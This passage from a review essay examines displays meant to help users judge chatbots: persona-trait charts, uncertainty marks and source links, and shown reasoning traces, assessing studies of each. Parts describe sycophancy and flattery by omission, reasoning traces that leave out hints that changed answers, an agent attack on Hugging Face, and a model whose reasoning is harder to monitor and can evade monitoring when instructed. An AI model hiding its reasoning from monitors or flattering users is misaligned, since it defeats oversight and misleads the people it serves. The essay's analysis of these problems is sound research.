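√(1.38² / 6) ≈ 0.56.

This one disagreement produces an error almost as large as the average participant's error over all six traits. If the replies were kind, P224 described them correctly, but the study counted that as a serious mistake. A participant in the same position who lowered their rating to match a chart would have appeared to improve.

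P224 could still have been wrong, because a negative empathy score might give early warning that a chatbot writing kind replies now will write cold ones later. The study did not test whether the score predicts this change.

The same problem makes it hard to interpret the finding that people became less accurate after chatting. The conversation may have misled them, or it may have given them good evidence about the chatbot's replies that the scores did not reflect.

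The 52 per cent figure for getting the direction right is also suspiciously low, because most people can tell a toxic chatbot from a respectful one. It may be low because a score of zero is not neutral. In the two-number example, the empathetic average (3, 1) scores (3 × 2 + 1 × 1)/5 = 1.4 on the persona vector (2, 1), while the detached average (1, 0) scores (1 × 2 + 0 × 1)/5 = 0.4. A typical detached reply would therefore appear on the chart as somewhat empathetic.

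The two averages always score exactly 1 apart, but zero isn't necessarily halfway between them. A designer could correct this by subtracting the midpoint, 0.9 in the example, so that the averages score 0.5 and −0.5. It is unclear how far off-centre the real persona vectors were, but even a small offset could reverse the label on a chatbot with a mild trait.

The charts did not help people get the direction right either. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of the main result, that participants copied the chart, because anyone who copied the final version of the updating chart would have got nearly every direction right.

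The chart may have helped people mainly by showing them that the scores were less extreme than they had assumed. Suppose all six scores are 0.3 away from zero and someone gets the direction right for three of them. If all their ratings are 0.8 away from zero, they are off by 0.5 on three traits and by 1.1 on the other three, for an overall error of 0.85. If their ratings are only 0.4 away from zero, they are off by 0.1 and 0.7, and the overall error drops to 0.50. They would appear much more accurate without knowing any better whether the chatbot is honest or sycophantic.

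### How far the researchers' defence reaches

Karny and colleagues defend their use of the scores by citing a more thorough validation than in the first study. Claude wrote 100 system prompts for each trait, ten at each of ten levels, and the scores followed the requested levels closely, with an R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits. To check Claude's work, three people, including one of the researchers, rated 60 of these prompts. Their ratings differed from the requested level by an average of about one point on the ten-point scale.

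The validation is good evidence that the scores reflect the model's instructions, but much weaker evidence that they describe the replies users see, because the three people rated only the prompts. P224's rating, for example, was of a conversation, and no independent reader checked whether the score or the participant described it more accurately.

The high R² may also be easier to achieve than it looks. A prompt asking for a lot of empathy uses different words from one asking for very little, so a classifier that counts words might separate them too, as Garg's did with TalkTuner's invented users. Half of the validation questions came from the set the researchers had used to build the persona vectors. They also used the validation results to choose the layer with the best fit, which would make the fit look somewhat better than it would be on new data.

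Their other defence is that participants had to combine information from several turns. The chart showed scores for one turn at a time, so participants could not read the average off it.

This is a good answer to the charge of copying when people rated the whole conversation. It doesn't apply to the ratings made before the chat, when the chart was next to the rating form and showed the same starting scores that the researchers used to mark the answers. The pre-chat comparison produced the largest effect in the study. Combining several readings also doesn't make them accurate, because averaging doesn't remove an error they all share.

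The experiment does support the claim that ordinary people can read a chart like this and use it to adjust their description of a chatbot. That was not obvious from TalkTuner's small, highly educated group of users.

### Sycophancy, short sessions and harm

Sycophancy is hard to notice in text, so a chart that measured it well would be especially useful. But the sycophancy score barely rose when the researchers tried to raise it. In simulated conversations with the assistant, messages written to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while messages written to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. The role-play chatbot's sycophancy score rose by 0.14. Messages written to elicit honesty changed the assistant's sycophancy score more, lowering it by 0.23.

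Llama may not have flattered the user even when invited to, in which case the unchanged sycophancy score was accurate. Or its replies may have become much more flattering without the score rising. The researchers would need independent ratings of the replies to tell which happened. Until then, a low sycophancy score is not very reassuring to a user.

The sessions also lasted only ten minutes. Karny and colleagues note that the riskiest conversations, such as those with companion chatbots, can last for weeks and hundreds of turns. An updating chart might be more useful in these conversations because the chatbot has more time to change. But people might also stop looking at the chart, or rely on it instead of reading the chatbot's replies carefully.

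Neither study measured harm. A study of harm could record whether people with a chart reject flattering advice or leave a conversation that has become hostile, and whether they are better off a month later. The closest evidence comes from the first study, in which people could have used the chart to make their chatbot less sycophantic but made no detectable change.

### Reading activations or classifying the text

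A designer could draw the same chart without activations by having another language model read the conversation and rate each trait. Karny and colleagues decided against this because such a classifier has access only to the text. They argue that a model might put agreeing with a user's bias ahead of accuracy without its reply showing this. Activation scores are also available earlier and take little extra computation.

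A classifier with access to the facts can detect a chatbot agreeing with a false claim, but omissions are harder to detect. Suppose someone who is clearly proud of their business plan shows it to a chatbot. The chatbot praises the plan's real strengths and leaves out a serious flaw that it would have mentioned to a more neutral user. Every sentence is true, so the user has no reason to be suspicious, and a classifier would have to find the flaw itself. An activation score might reveal that the chatbot was withholding criticism, but the MIT experiments did not test this.

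Classifying personality from text is difficult too. Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, built a virtual patient for medical training that becomes more or less cooperative depending on how the user talks to it. To adapt, the system needs ratings of how dominant and how warm each message is. The researchers tested several language models on 109 German messages that three experts with a background in psychology had rated.

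The best models exactly matched the experts' median rating for only about 30 per cent of messages, but were within one point for roughly 70 per cent. A model that was good at rating one trait could be poor at rating the other. GPT-4.1 matched the experts on warmth for 32 per cent of messages but on dominance for at most 5.5 per cent. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, at about 0.6 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The task is difficult partly because many real messages, such as "Okay", contain little evidence of personality.

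The virtual patient also shows that a personality chart can be drawn from text alone. In developer mode, the software colours each message by its ratings and plots the user and the chatbot on a circle. Pielage and colleagues did not show these displays to the 40 people who tested the patient, so there is no evidence about how users would respond to them.

A fair comparison of the two methods would need expert ratings like these for the replies in conversations such as P224's, from raters who hadn't seen the chart or the scores. Researchers could then check whether the activation scores or the text classifier came closer to the raters' judgments. If the raters agreed with each other no better than the German experts did, neither method could be expected to match them very closely.

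Raters would not be enough to identify sycophancy, because they might miss the same omissions as other readers. Researchers could instead ask the chatbot to assess the same flawed business plan twice, once for a neutral user and once for a user who says they are proud of it. If the flaw appeared only in the first assessment, and this difference held up over repeated runs, that would be good evidence that the second was sycophantic. Researchers could then check whether either method had flagged the second reply without the first for comparison.

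The text classifier should get the user's messages as well as the replies. The activation at the end of a user's message already reflects what the user wrote, so a classifier given only the replies would be at an unfair disadvantage.

Testing the effect on users would take another experiment, in which one group sees activation scores, another sees the same chart drawn from text ratings, and a third sees scores from someone else's conversation. If people in the third group adjusted their ratings to match the irrelevant scores, that would show that they follow a chart whether or not it is accurate. All three groups would then do a task with a known right answer, such as deciding which of the chatbot's assessments to accept. If the activation scores led to clearly better decisions than the text ratings, that would be a good reason to ask companies to provide them.

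## Marking uncertain answers: highlights, scores and source links

Uncertainty displays are easier to test than personality charts because people can look up a drug dose but not how empathetic a chatbot is. Researchers can give people questions with known answers, mark the doubtful parts of a chatbot's replies, and count how many errors people still accept. Such marks affect how people use a chatbot, though not always as their designers intended.

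### Where an uncertainty figure comes from

The most direct estimate uses the probability that the model computed for each token before the software picked it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these probabilities into marks on words. Where a word had several tokens, they averaged the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities:

u = 1 − exp[(ln p_1 + … + ln p_n) / n].

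Here u is the word's uncertainty, and p_1 to p_n are the probabilities of its n tokens. If the word "uncertainty" consists of "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, its uncertainty is about 26 per cent.

A false sentence can score well on every word. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed some people a wrong answer about labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. It gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily, when the correct answer was 100 mg. Suppose a model makes this mistake with the following probabilities:

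| Word | The | usual | starting | dose | is | 500 | mg | twice | daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The least certain word is "500", with an uncertainty of only 10 per cent, so a display that coloured words above 20 per cent would leave the whole sentence uncoloured. The model's probabilities reflect which words usually come next, and it may have learned from text in which "500 mg twice daily" is a common phrase, perhaps about other drugs. Multiplying all nine word probabilities gives a 0.74 chance of the model writing this exact sentence, which is different from the chance that the dose is right.

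The opposite error also happens. If the model had been equally likely to begin with "Treatment", the probability of "The" would be near 0.5, and the display would colour a word that contains no claim.

Asking the same question several times avoids the problem with wording, because software can group answers that mean the same thing. If ten attempts give six different doses, the model is probably guessing. But if it has learned the wrong dose, it may give 500 mg nine times out of ten, and the display would show 90 per cent agreement. The method also requires generating ten answers instead of one.

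A simpler option is to have the model generate a confidence score with its answer. This works with any chatbot, but the score is generated text like the rest of the answer and may be inaccurate. Villavicencio and colleagues note that current confidence estimates are often still too high when the answer is wrong.

Finally, a separate program can split an answer into claims and compare each with trusted documents. Checking against a prescribing guide would reveal the 500 mg error. The program needs the right document, though, and it has to detect the claim. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model extracts claims from scientific text. The model found 88 per cent of the claims that people had marked in biomedical abstracts, and 62 per cent in a second collection, whose claims came from an older language model. A claim that the program misses gets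 no mark, so a reader may assume that it passed.

Of these four estimates, only word probabilities require data from inside the model, so outsiders could produce the other three themselves.

### Forms of display

A system can show an estimate of uncertainty in several forms, which differ in how precisely they identify the uncertain part of an answer and in what the user can do about it.

Hedged wording is the simplest way to mark an uncertain answer, and it works even when a chatbot speaks aloud. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested it in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). According to Villavicencio and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers that began with a first-person hedge like the one in the title, while an impersonal statement that there was some uncertainty worked less well. Both express much the same doubt, so a designer could lose much of the benefit by changing the phrasing slightly.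 The result also complicates the question of whether a chatbot should call itself "I", which Viégas and Wattenberg left open, because human-sounding language may be the better warning even if it misleads people about what they are talking to.

A single score for the whole answer is quick to read but does not show which claims are doubtful. If an answer contains nine true claims and one false one, a score of 90 per cent does not show the reader which to check. People also disagree about what the score means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who variously took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. One woman took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the conversation.

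Colouring individual words shows exactly where the doubt lies, but people check claims, so marking each claim suits them better. The software must then divide the answer into claims sensibly, which is hard when one sentence qualifies another.

Links give users a source to inspect instead of an estimate, but users still have to open the page, find the passage and judge whether it supports the claim. Warren and colleagues' interviewees liked having sources but admitted they might not read them when in a hurry. Some had followed links to pages that didn't exist. Most wanted the relevant excerpt to appear next to the answer. A link can also reassure people who never open it. Biswas and Lin cite 2025 work by Ding and colleagues in which citations could raise trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

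### Three displays compared on medical questions

Villavicencio and colleagues tested how the level of detail affects people's behaviour. Their 192 participants lived in the United States, had used language models before and did not work in medicine. Nearly all had a degree. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers that GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, had written in advance. Half of those answers were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open links in the answer or search Google in a panel on the same screen.

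The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four versions:

- One group saw the answer without marks.
- Another saw uncertain words shaded red, with darker red for more uncertainty. They could hover over a word for its exact figure, or hide the shading below a chosen level.
- Another saw a diagram that connected the answer's main claim to the arguments supporting or attacking it, with an uncertainty percentage on each.
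- The last group saw one red bar for the uncertainty of the whole answer.

The word marks came from token probabilities. For the diagram and the bar, the researchers had the model state its own uncertainty.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
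| Shaded words | 73.0% | no significant drop | no significant drop | 4.16 | 64.8% |
| Diagram of claims | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| One bar | 65.7% | no significant drop | no significant drop | 4.09 | 61.7% |

Shading doubtful words made people more likely to agree with the AI, the opposite of what a warning should do. When the AI was right, people agreed with it 88.6 per cent of the time with shading and 82.7 per cent without. When it was wrong, they agreed 57.3 per cent of the time with shading and 51.7 per cent without. Half the AI's answers were right, so the gain in accuracy of about six points on those cancelled a similar loss on the rest.

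Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure readers about individual words. This makes sense if most words are unshaded, since a reader may assume that every unshaded word is safe, even when one of them gives a wrong dose.

People who saw the diagram agreed with the AI about as often as the group without marks, but they clicked links and searched the web less often. The researchers think participants used the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. The percentages may not have caused this, because the diagram also rearranged the answer into arguments for and against. That clear layout might have made the answer seem better examined even without figures. The researchers used a different method and picture for each level of detail because real systems do, so the results can't be attributed to the level of detail alone.

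The drop in web searches may have been less harmful than it sounds. People with the diagram searched on 33.9 per cent of questions where the AI was wrong and 15.7 per cent where it was right, while the group without marks showed no significant difference. The diagram may therefore have helped people skip searches they didn't need, but they answered no more questions correctly.

Both the diagram and the bar lowered people's confidence in their own answers, by 0.40 and 0.23 standard deviations. This was probably an improvement, because participants without marks rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 but got about a third of the questions wrong.

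Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Villavicencio and colleagues blame overconfident estimates and hard questions. One participant described checking carefully on the web and being very confident, yet got half the questions wrong. The choice of questions may also have contributed, because the researchers balanced the set by whether the AI was right and by how uncertain it was. If they balanced these independently, high uncertainty was as common on right answers as on wrong ones, so the marks could not have helped anyone tell them apart. The experiment would then be poor evidence of how much accurate marks could help, though still good evidence of how people react to marks.

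The researchers compared many outcomes, and several differences, including the rise in agreement with shaded words, only just reached statistical significance. Another team should repeat the experiment before designers abandon shading.

### Confidence labels unrelated to the truth

Warren and colleagues, who included researchers at Meta, tested whether people follow a display regardless of its accuracy by using marks that carried no information. Their experiment included 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant studied a screenshot of one chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, and the chatbot's answer was either right or wrong.

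Some screenshots had no mark. Others had a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a confidence figure of 85 or 30 per cent, source icons, or source icons with a confident or doubtful sentence in the answer. Right and wrong answers both appeared with high and low confidence, so the marks did not indicate whether an answer was correct.

People who saw a confidence mark rated right answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, on average, and wrong answers 3.62. They also gave answers marked high-confidence an average of 3.77, and those marked low-confidence 3.62. Although the mark was uninformative, it affected their ratings as much as whether the answer was right. Both effects were small, but they suggest that a company could make its errors more believable just by labelling them "high confidence".

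The form of the mark made little difference. The plain label and the source icons produced slightly more trust than the percentage (d = 0.13 and 0.16), although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. On several measures, the marks did no better than showing nothing. Participants gave medical answers lower trust ratings than other answers, whatever the mark.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right. The differences in trust between the forms disappeared, and participants trusted right answers far more than wrong ones (d = 1.94). This is unsurprising, because people don't need a confidence label once they know whether an answer is right. In ordinary use, nobody tells them, so the ratings from before the reveal are more relevant. The reveal also showed a drawback of false confidence, as trust fell more on average after a high-confidence mark than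 after a low one.

Participants only rated a screenshot. They had nothing to check and no decision to make, so the study can't show whether anyone would have acted on the wrong dose.

### PaperTrail: evidence for every claim

PaperTrail automates much of the checking that source links leave to the user. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built it for researchers who use a chatbot to ask questions about scientific papers. It extracts claims from the chatbot's answer and the papers, then matches them. Clicking a claim in the answer brings up the matching claim in a paper and the evidence for it. Teal cards show relevant claims that the answer included, red cards show those it left out, and a bar shows the proportion included.

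Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA improved an AI-written comparison of four papers about missions to Mars and an AI-written defence of one of those papers against possible criticism. They had about twenty minutes for each task, and used PaperTrail for one and an ordinary interface for the other. The ordinary interface linked sentences in the answer to passages in the papers.

Participants trusted the language model less after using PaperTrail. Their average rating was 3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 after using ordinary links (d = 0.44, p = 0.015). To see whether they also relied on it less, the researchers measured how much of the AI's draft survived:

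reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version).

They left out very common words and treated different forms of a word as the same. If both versions had 150 words and a participant replaced 40 of them, reliance would be 1 − 40/150 ≈ 0.73. Average reliance was 0.73 with ordinary links and 0.75 with PaperTrail, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.313).

So people became more suspicious of the text but kept about as much of it. More than half mentioned the lack of time, and several complained that the system was slow. One wrote that the deadline had made them depend more on the AI. Participants also rated PaperTrail less usable than the links (4.48 compared with 5.05), and one described it as cluttered on a small laptop screen.

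The study had 26 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest change in reliance. The measure also counts edits regardless of whether they improve the text. Someone who used PaperTrail to confirm that a paragraph was correct, and rightly left it alone, would score as relying on the AI completely. The researchers would have needed to count the errors left in the final texts to find out whether the display improved the work.

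### How often people check outside the laboratory

People in these experiments knew they were in a study, and some had a search panel beside the answer. Biswas and Lin looked at recorded conversations instead. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, they asked for support or disputed it in 28.7 per cent of cases, and otherwise carried on without visible objection.

A minority of conversations accounted for much of this questioning. Among conversations with at least five such replies, more than 70 per cent of the replies in the most sceptical tenth contained questions or objections. Conversations that began with technical problems were more likely to be in this tenth than those that began with writing tasks.

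Uncertain wording made little difference. After a hedged answer, the ratio of users asking for supporting evidence to users carrying on was 1.10 times as high as after other answers. Answers with web addresses were more strongly associated with both questions and objections. Records of past conversations can't show whether the links prompted these responses or whether users who care about evidence were more likely to request links.

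The 28.7 per cent figure probably understates how much checking people do, because someone who looks up an answer in another window leaves no trace in the transcript. In surveys, people report much more checking. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, mostly students and frequent chatbot users, and 67.3 per cent agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, about 95 per cent said they checked at least sometimes, but only 14 people said they always did. Surveys like these probably overstate checking, since most people know they ought to do it.

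Pyae also found no detectable relationship between trusting a chatbot and double-checking it (r = 0.01). He measured each with a single question, so he could have missed a weak relationship. But the result fits with PaperTrail, where lower trust did not lead to more editing. Displays designed to lower people's trust may therefore not make them check more.

### When a mark helps

A mark can improve decisions if wrong answers are more likely than right ones to carry it and the user can act on it. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and a display flags six of the wrong ones and nine of the right ones. A user who checks only the 15 flagged answers will find six errors, if each check shows whether the answer is right. A user who checks 30 answers at random will find three errors on average.

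The same marks could lead a careful user to catch slightly fewer errors. Someone who used to check 70 answers at random would have found seven errors. If they now check only the flagged answers, they will find six. They save 55 checks but miss one more error, which is acceptable for holiday plans but not for drug doses. Whether it matters that marks replace checking therefore depends on how good the marks are, how much the person checked before, and how serious an error would be.

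Programming is a favourable case because a programmer can correct a doubtful line and run the code to see if it works. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, in which highlighting code that was likely to need editing helped programmers finish faster. As the title suggests, marking what the user will probably have to change can be more useful than marking words to which the model assigned a low probability.

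Source links can also help people who open them. Warren and colleagues describe another experiment, from 2025, in which Kim and colleagues found that people who checked the sources got better at judging when to rely on an answer, although they still accepted some wrong ones. A link that nobody opens can only affect trust. Similarly, PaperTrail changed users' trust without detectably changing their behaviour, because they had the evidence but little time to act on it.

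In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson found that highlighting uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. A display that highlighted everything could have the same effect, so a drop in accepted errors is not enough to show that a mark works. Experiments need to report results for right and wrong answers separately, as Villavicencio and colleagues did.

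### Harms that are not factual errors

People also want to know how confident a chatbot is about personal matters. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 58 per cent said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about relationship and family advice, compared with 79 per cent for health and 42 per cent for role-play and games.

Personal advice rarely has a right answer, so nobody could calibrate a confidence percentage attached to it, but the percentage might still make the advice more persuasive.

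The usual estimates would also miss most sycophancy. A chatbot that sides with whoever describes a quarrel could do so in ten out of ten attempts, which would look like perfect agreement. It might also assign a high probability to each word of "you did nothing wrong" and could rate its own confidence as high. As with the business plan, a better test would be to describe the quarrel once from each person's side and see whether the chatbot agrees with both. None of these experiments showed users a comparison like that.

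Harmful conversations often contain factual claims, and a checker could help with those. Bing's quarrel with a user over the *Avatar* film began with a mistake about the year. Marking the claim that it was 2022, with a link to a calendar, would have settled the matter for any user who had doubts. It would not have stopped the insults, and this user's phone already showed the right date. A checker would be more useful to someone whose chatbot supports a delusion with invented research, if that person is still willing to consult a source. A checker has no document to compare with a statement such as Qwen's assurance that a user was not losing touch with reality.

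A display like PaperTrail's red cards might expose flattery by omission, such as praising a business plan without mentioning its serious flaw. But PaperTrail finds omissions by comparing an answer with papers that someone has already chosen. A checklist of common reasons businesses fail might replace those papers when the answer is about a business plan. In a quarrel between two people, the missing information is often the other person's account, which the system doesn't have.

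## Showing the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, and that text may include things the reply leaves out. For example, a chatbot giving advice about a quarrel may write down how the other person probably sees it, then omit this from its advice. Showing users the reasoning doesn't require probes, but it helps only if the reasoning reflects what produced the reply and people read it critically.

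### From trace to screen

Developers found that language models solve hard problems more often when they first write out the steps, called a chain of thought. As *ReTrace* (2025) explains, developers then trained models specifically to do this. The text such a model writes before its answer is called its reasoning trace.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reproduces a trace from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose traces can be inspected. The model was asked to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. It states a shortcut, writes "But wait: Is that property always valid?", proves that it is, and reaches the right answer, π²/4 − 2. It then checks the same conditions again.

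Another model's summary of this trace leaves out the doubts and wrongly describes the expression as symmetric. The trace describes only the limits, −π/2 and π/2, as symmetric. A summary is also generated text, so it can introduce errors of its own.

Most people see summaries of a model's reasoning. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries, while DeepSeek R1 provides the full trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that products such as ChatGPT often hide the intermediate steps. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) give two reasons for companies to withhold raw traces: competitors could train their own models on them, and they sometimes contain dangerous information.

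A trace is text, like the reply, so it can omit things the model has inferred about the user. If the model has inferred that a user is poor, this could shape both the trace and the reply without the words "low income" appearing in either. The trace seems to show the model's state because it contains hesitations and corrections much like a person's. It also affects the answer, because the model computes each new token from text that includes the steps it has already written.

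### Whether the trace reflects what produced the answer

Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) first asked a multiple-choice question, then repeated it with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured an answer the model had not chosen. If the model switches to the professor's answer and argues for it without mentioning the professor, its reasoning has left out what seems to have changed its answer.

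Turpin and colleagues reported such omissions in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, before companies sold models trained to reason at length. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning instead of the question. They cut it short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). If inserting a mistake into a step doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

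Models trained to reason seem to do better on hint tests. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three of them, including DeepSeek R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but it covered only hints that invite sycophancy, on one general-knowledge test. A 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers is nonetheless titled *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) suggests that whether a model discloses following someone's preference depends on how the preference was conveyed, which could complicate efforts to detect flattery.

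*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair point about the test, since a trace is much shorter than the computation behind it and has to leave things out. But a user would still want to know if the hint, such as a professor's opinion, had decided the answer, even if every stated reason also played a part.

Much of a trace may also be unnecessary. In question-answering tests, *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) found that the last line alone gave scores within 2.0 percentage points of the full trace, while removing that line lowered scores by 2.9 to 8.5 points. Someone checking the earlier steps would mostly have been checking text that the answer didn't need.

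### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

Companies also use software to check traces for signs of bad behaviour. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks this monitoring would probably have caught its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 if it had been running. A trace can therefore be useful even if it is imperfect, especially when a model writes its plans openly.

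Newer models may reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke safety rules less often overall. The results are therefore weak evidence that it hides anything from ordinary users, but they make it less reassuring when a reasoning trace contains nothing incriminating.

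Davies and Bearman found similar warnings from Anthropic about its most powerful models and from Google about Gemini 4 Argon, although Google still describes that model's reasoning as readable and informative. They note that Astra can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Fortune (2026) linked Astra to a design that does more of the work internally, but OpenAI has not confirmed the link. Experts told the magazine they feared other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

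Davies and Bearman want companies to give qualified outsiders access to raw traces and to publish measures of how readable and faithful the traces are. They audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none published all five measures they recommend. Users usually have only the summary, so they can check less than these outsiders could.

### Flawed reasoning in a confident voice

Even a faithful trace does not protect a reader who misses its flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this on moral judgments, where readers have no answer to look up. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture with a description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable.

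The researchers prepared sound reasoning for 400 situations. They left some of it intact and damaged the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" for a hedged version and "definitely" for a confident one. Half the verdicts matched the label that came with the situation. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

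| Reasoning shown | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People were much worse at noticing a missing step than a contradiction or a fabrication. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. But missing steps were also the most common fault in the explanations the researchers examined from six models.

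Participants who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as those who saw sound reasoning (averages of 3.12 and 3.23), while those who noticed an error averaged 1.99. It seems too strong to call the first group's trust blind, as the researchers do, because average trust was below the midpoint of the scale even when the reasoning was sound.

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They reported one in 50.4 per cent of cases with hedged wording, 47.0 per cent with neutral wording and 40.5 per cent with confident wording, while agreement and trust barely changed. These percentages seem to include cases where the reasoning was sound, since the three flawed versions alone would average about 58 per cent. Part of the drop may therefore come from people reporting fewer errors in sound reasoning. But the drop was largest when steps were missing, so the confident tone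 probably also made people miss some real errors.

The experiment may overestimate how many errors people notice in everyday use, because its participants had to answer a question about errors, which chatbot users seldom have to do.

### Five ways of presenting an answer

Palod and colleagues used problems that had known answers and that participants could follow but mostly could not solve. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave each person eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

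The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups each also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. Another model wrote these arguments afterwards, without access to R1's reasoning.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer |
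|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | not asked |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the model's full reasoning trace raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points compared with showing nothing, and left their acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. For the full trace, these figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. But the full trace did fail as a warning, because people who saw it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

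The group that saw arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, scoring seven points higher than the group that saw nothing. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

The best format also depends on how often the system is wrong. In the study, half the answers were wrong, and people judged them equally well with the full trace and with the two-sided arguments. If 90 answers in 100 were right and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, they would judge about 72 correctly with the trace, 66 with the two-sided arguments and 59 with neither. However, they would accept slightly more wrong answers with the trace than with the two-sided arguments.

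Summaries did worse than full traces overall. Among people who thought they might solve a problem given more time, those with a summary judged 51.8 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 61.7 per cent for those with the full trace. These subgroups are small, but the result counts against showing only summaries, as some companies do.

### Why plausible reasoning passes

Both experiments suggest that readers judge reasoning more by how well it reads and whether they like the conclusion than by whether each step follows. In the study by Park and colleagues, agreement with the verdict and trust in the system had a correlation of 0.82. People who agreed more also noticed fewer errors. The researchers caution that this does not prove agreement makes people careless, since finding an error is also a good reason to disagree.

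The last column of the table above is stronger evidence about fluency. Participants rated the arguments in favour as most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and the actual trace as least helpful. But a different model wrote the arguments afterwards, so they could not have shown how the AI reached its answer.

People were also more likely to accept the answer when they felt they understood. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time and judged it correctly 55.8 per cent of the time. When they called it unhelpful, those figures were 35.6 and 66.7 per cent. But they rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called the trace helpful because they had already decided the answer was right.

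Readers do notice visible contradictions in reasoning, and most of Park's participants caught them. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. A useful display might therefore show a hidden gap as a contradiction that readers can see.

### Formats that expose errors

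Breaking the reasoning into parts makes errors easier to find. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 American undergraduates check solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read ordinary text. A second stepped through the text with matching numbers shown in the same colour, a third saw lines resembling computer code, and a fourth saw a diagram linking each quantity to the next.

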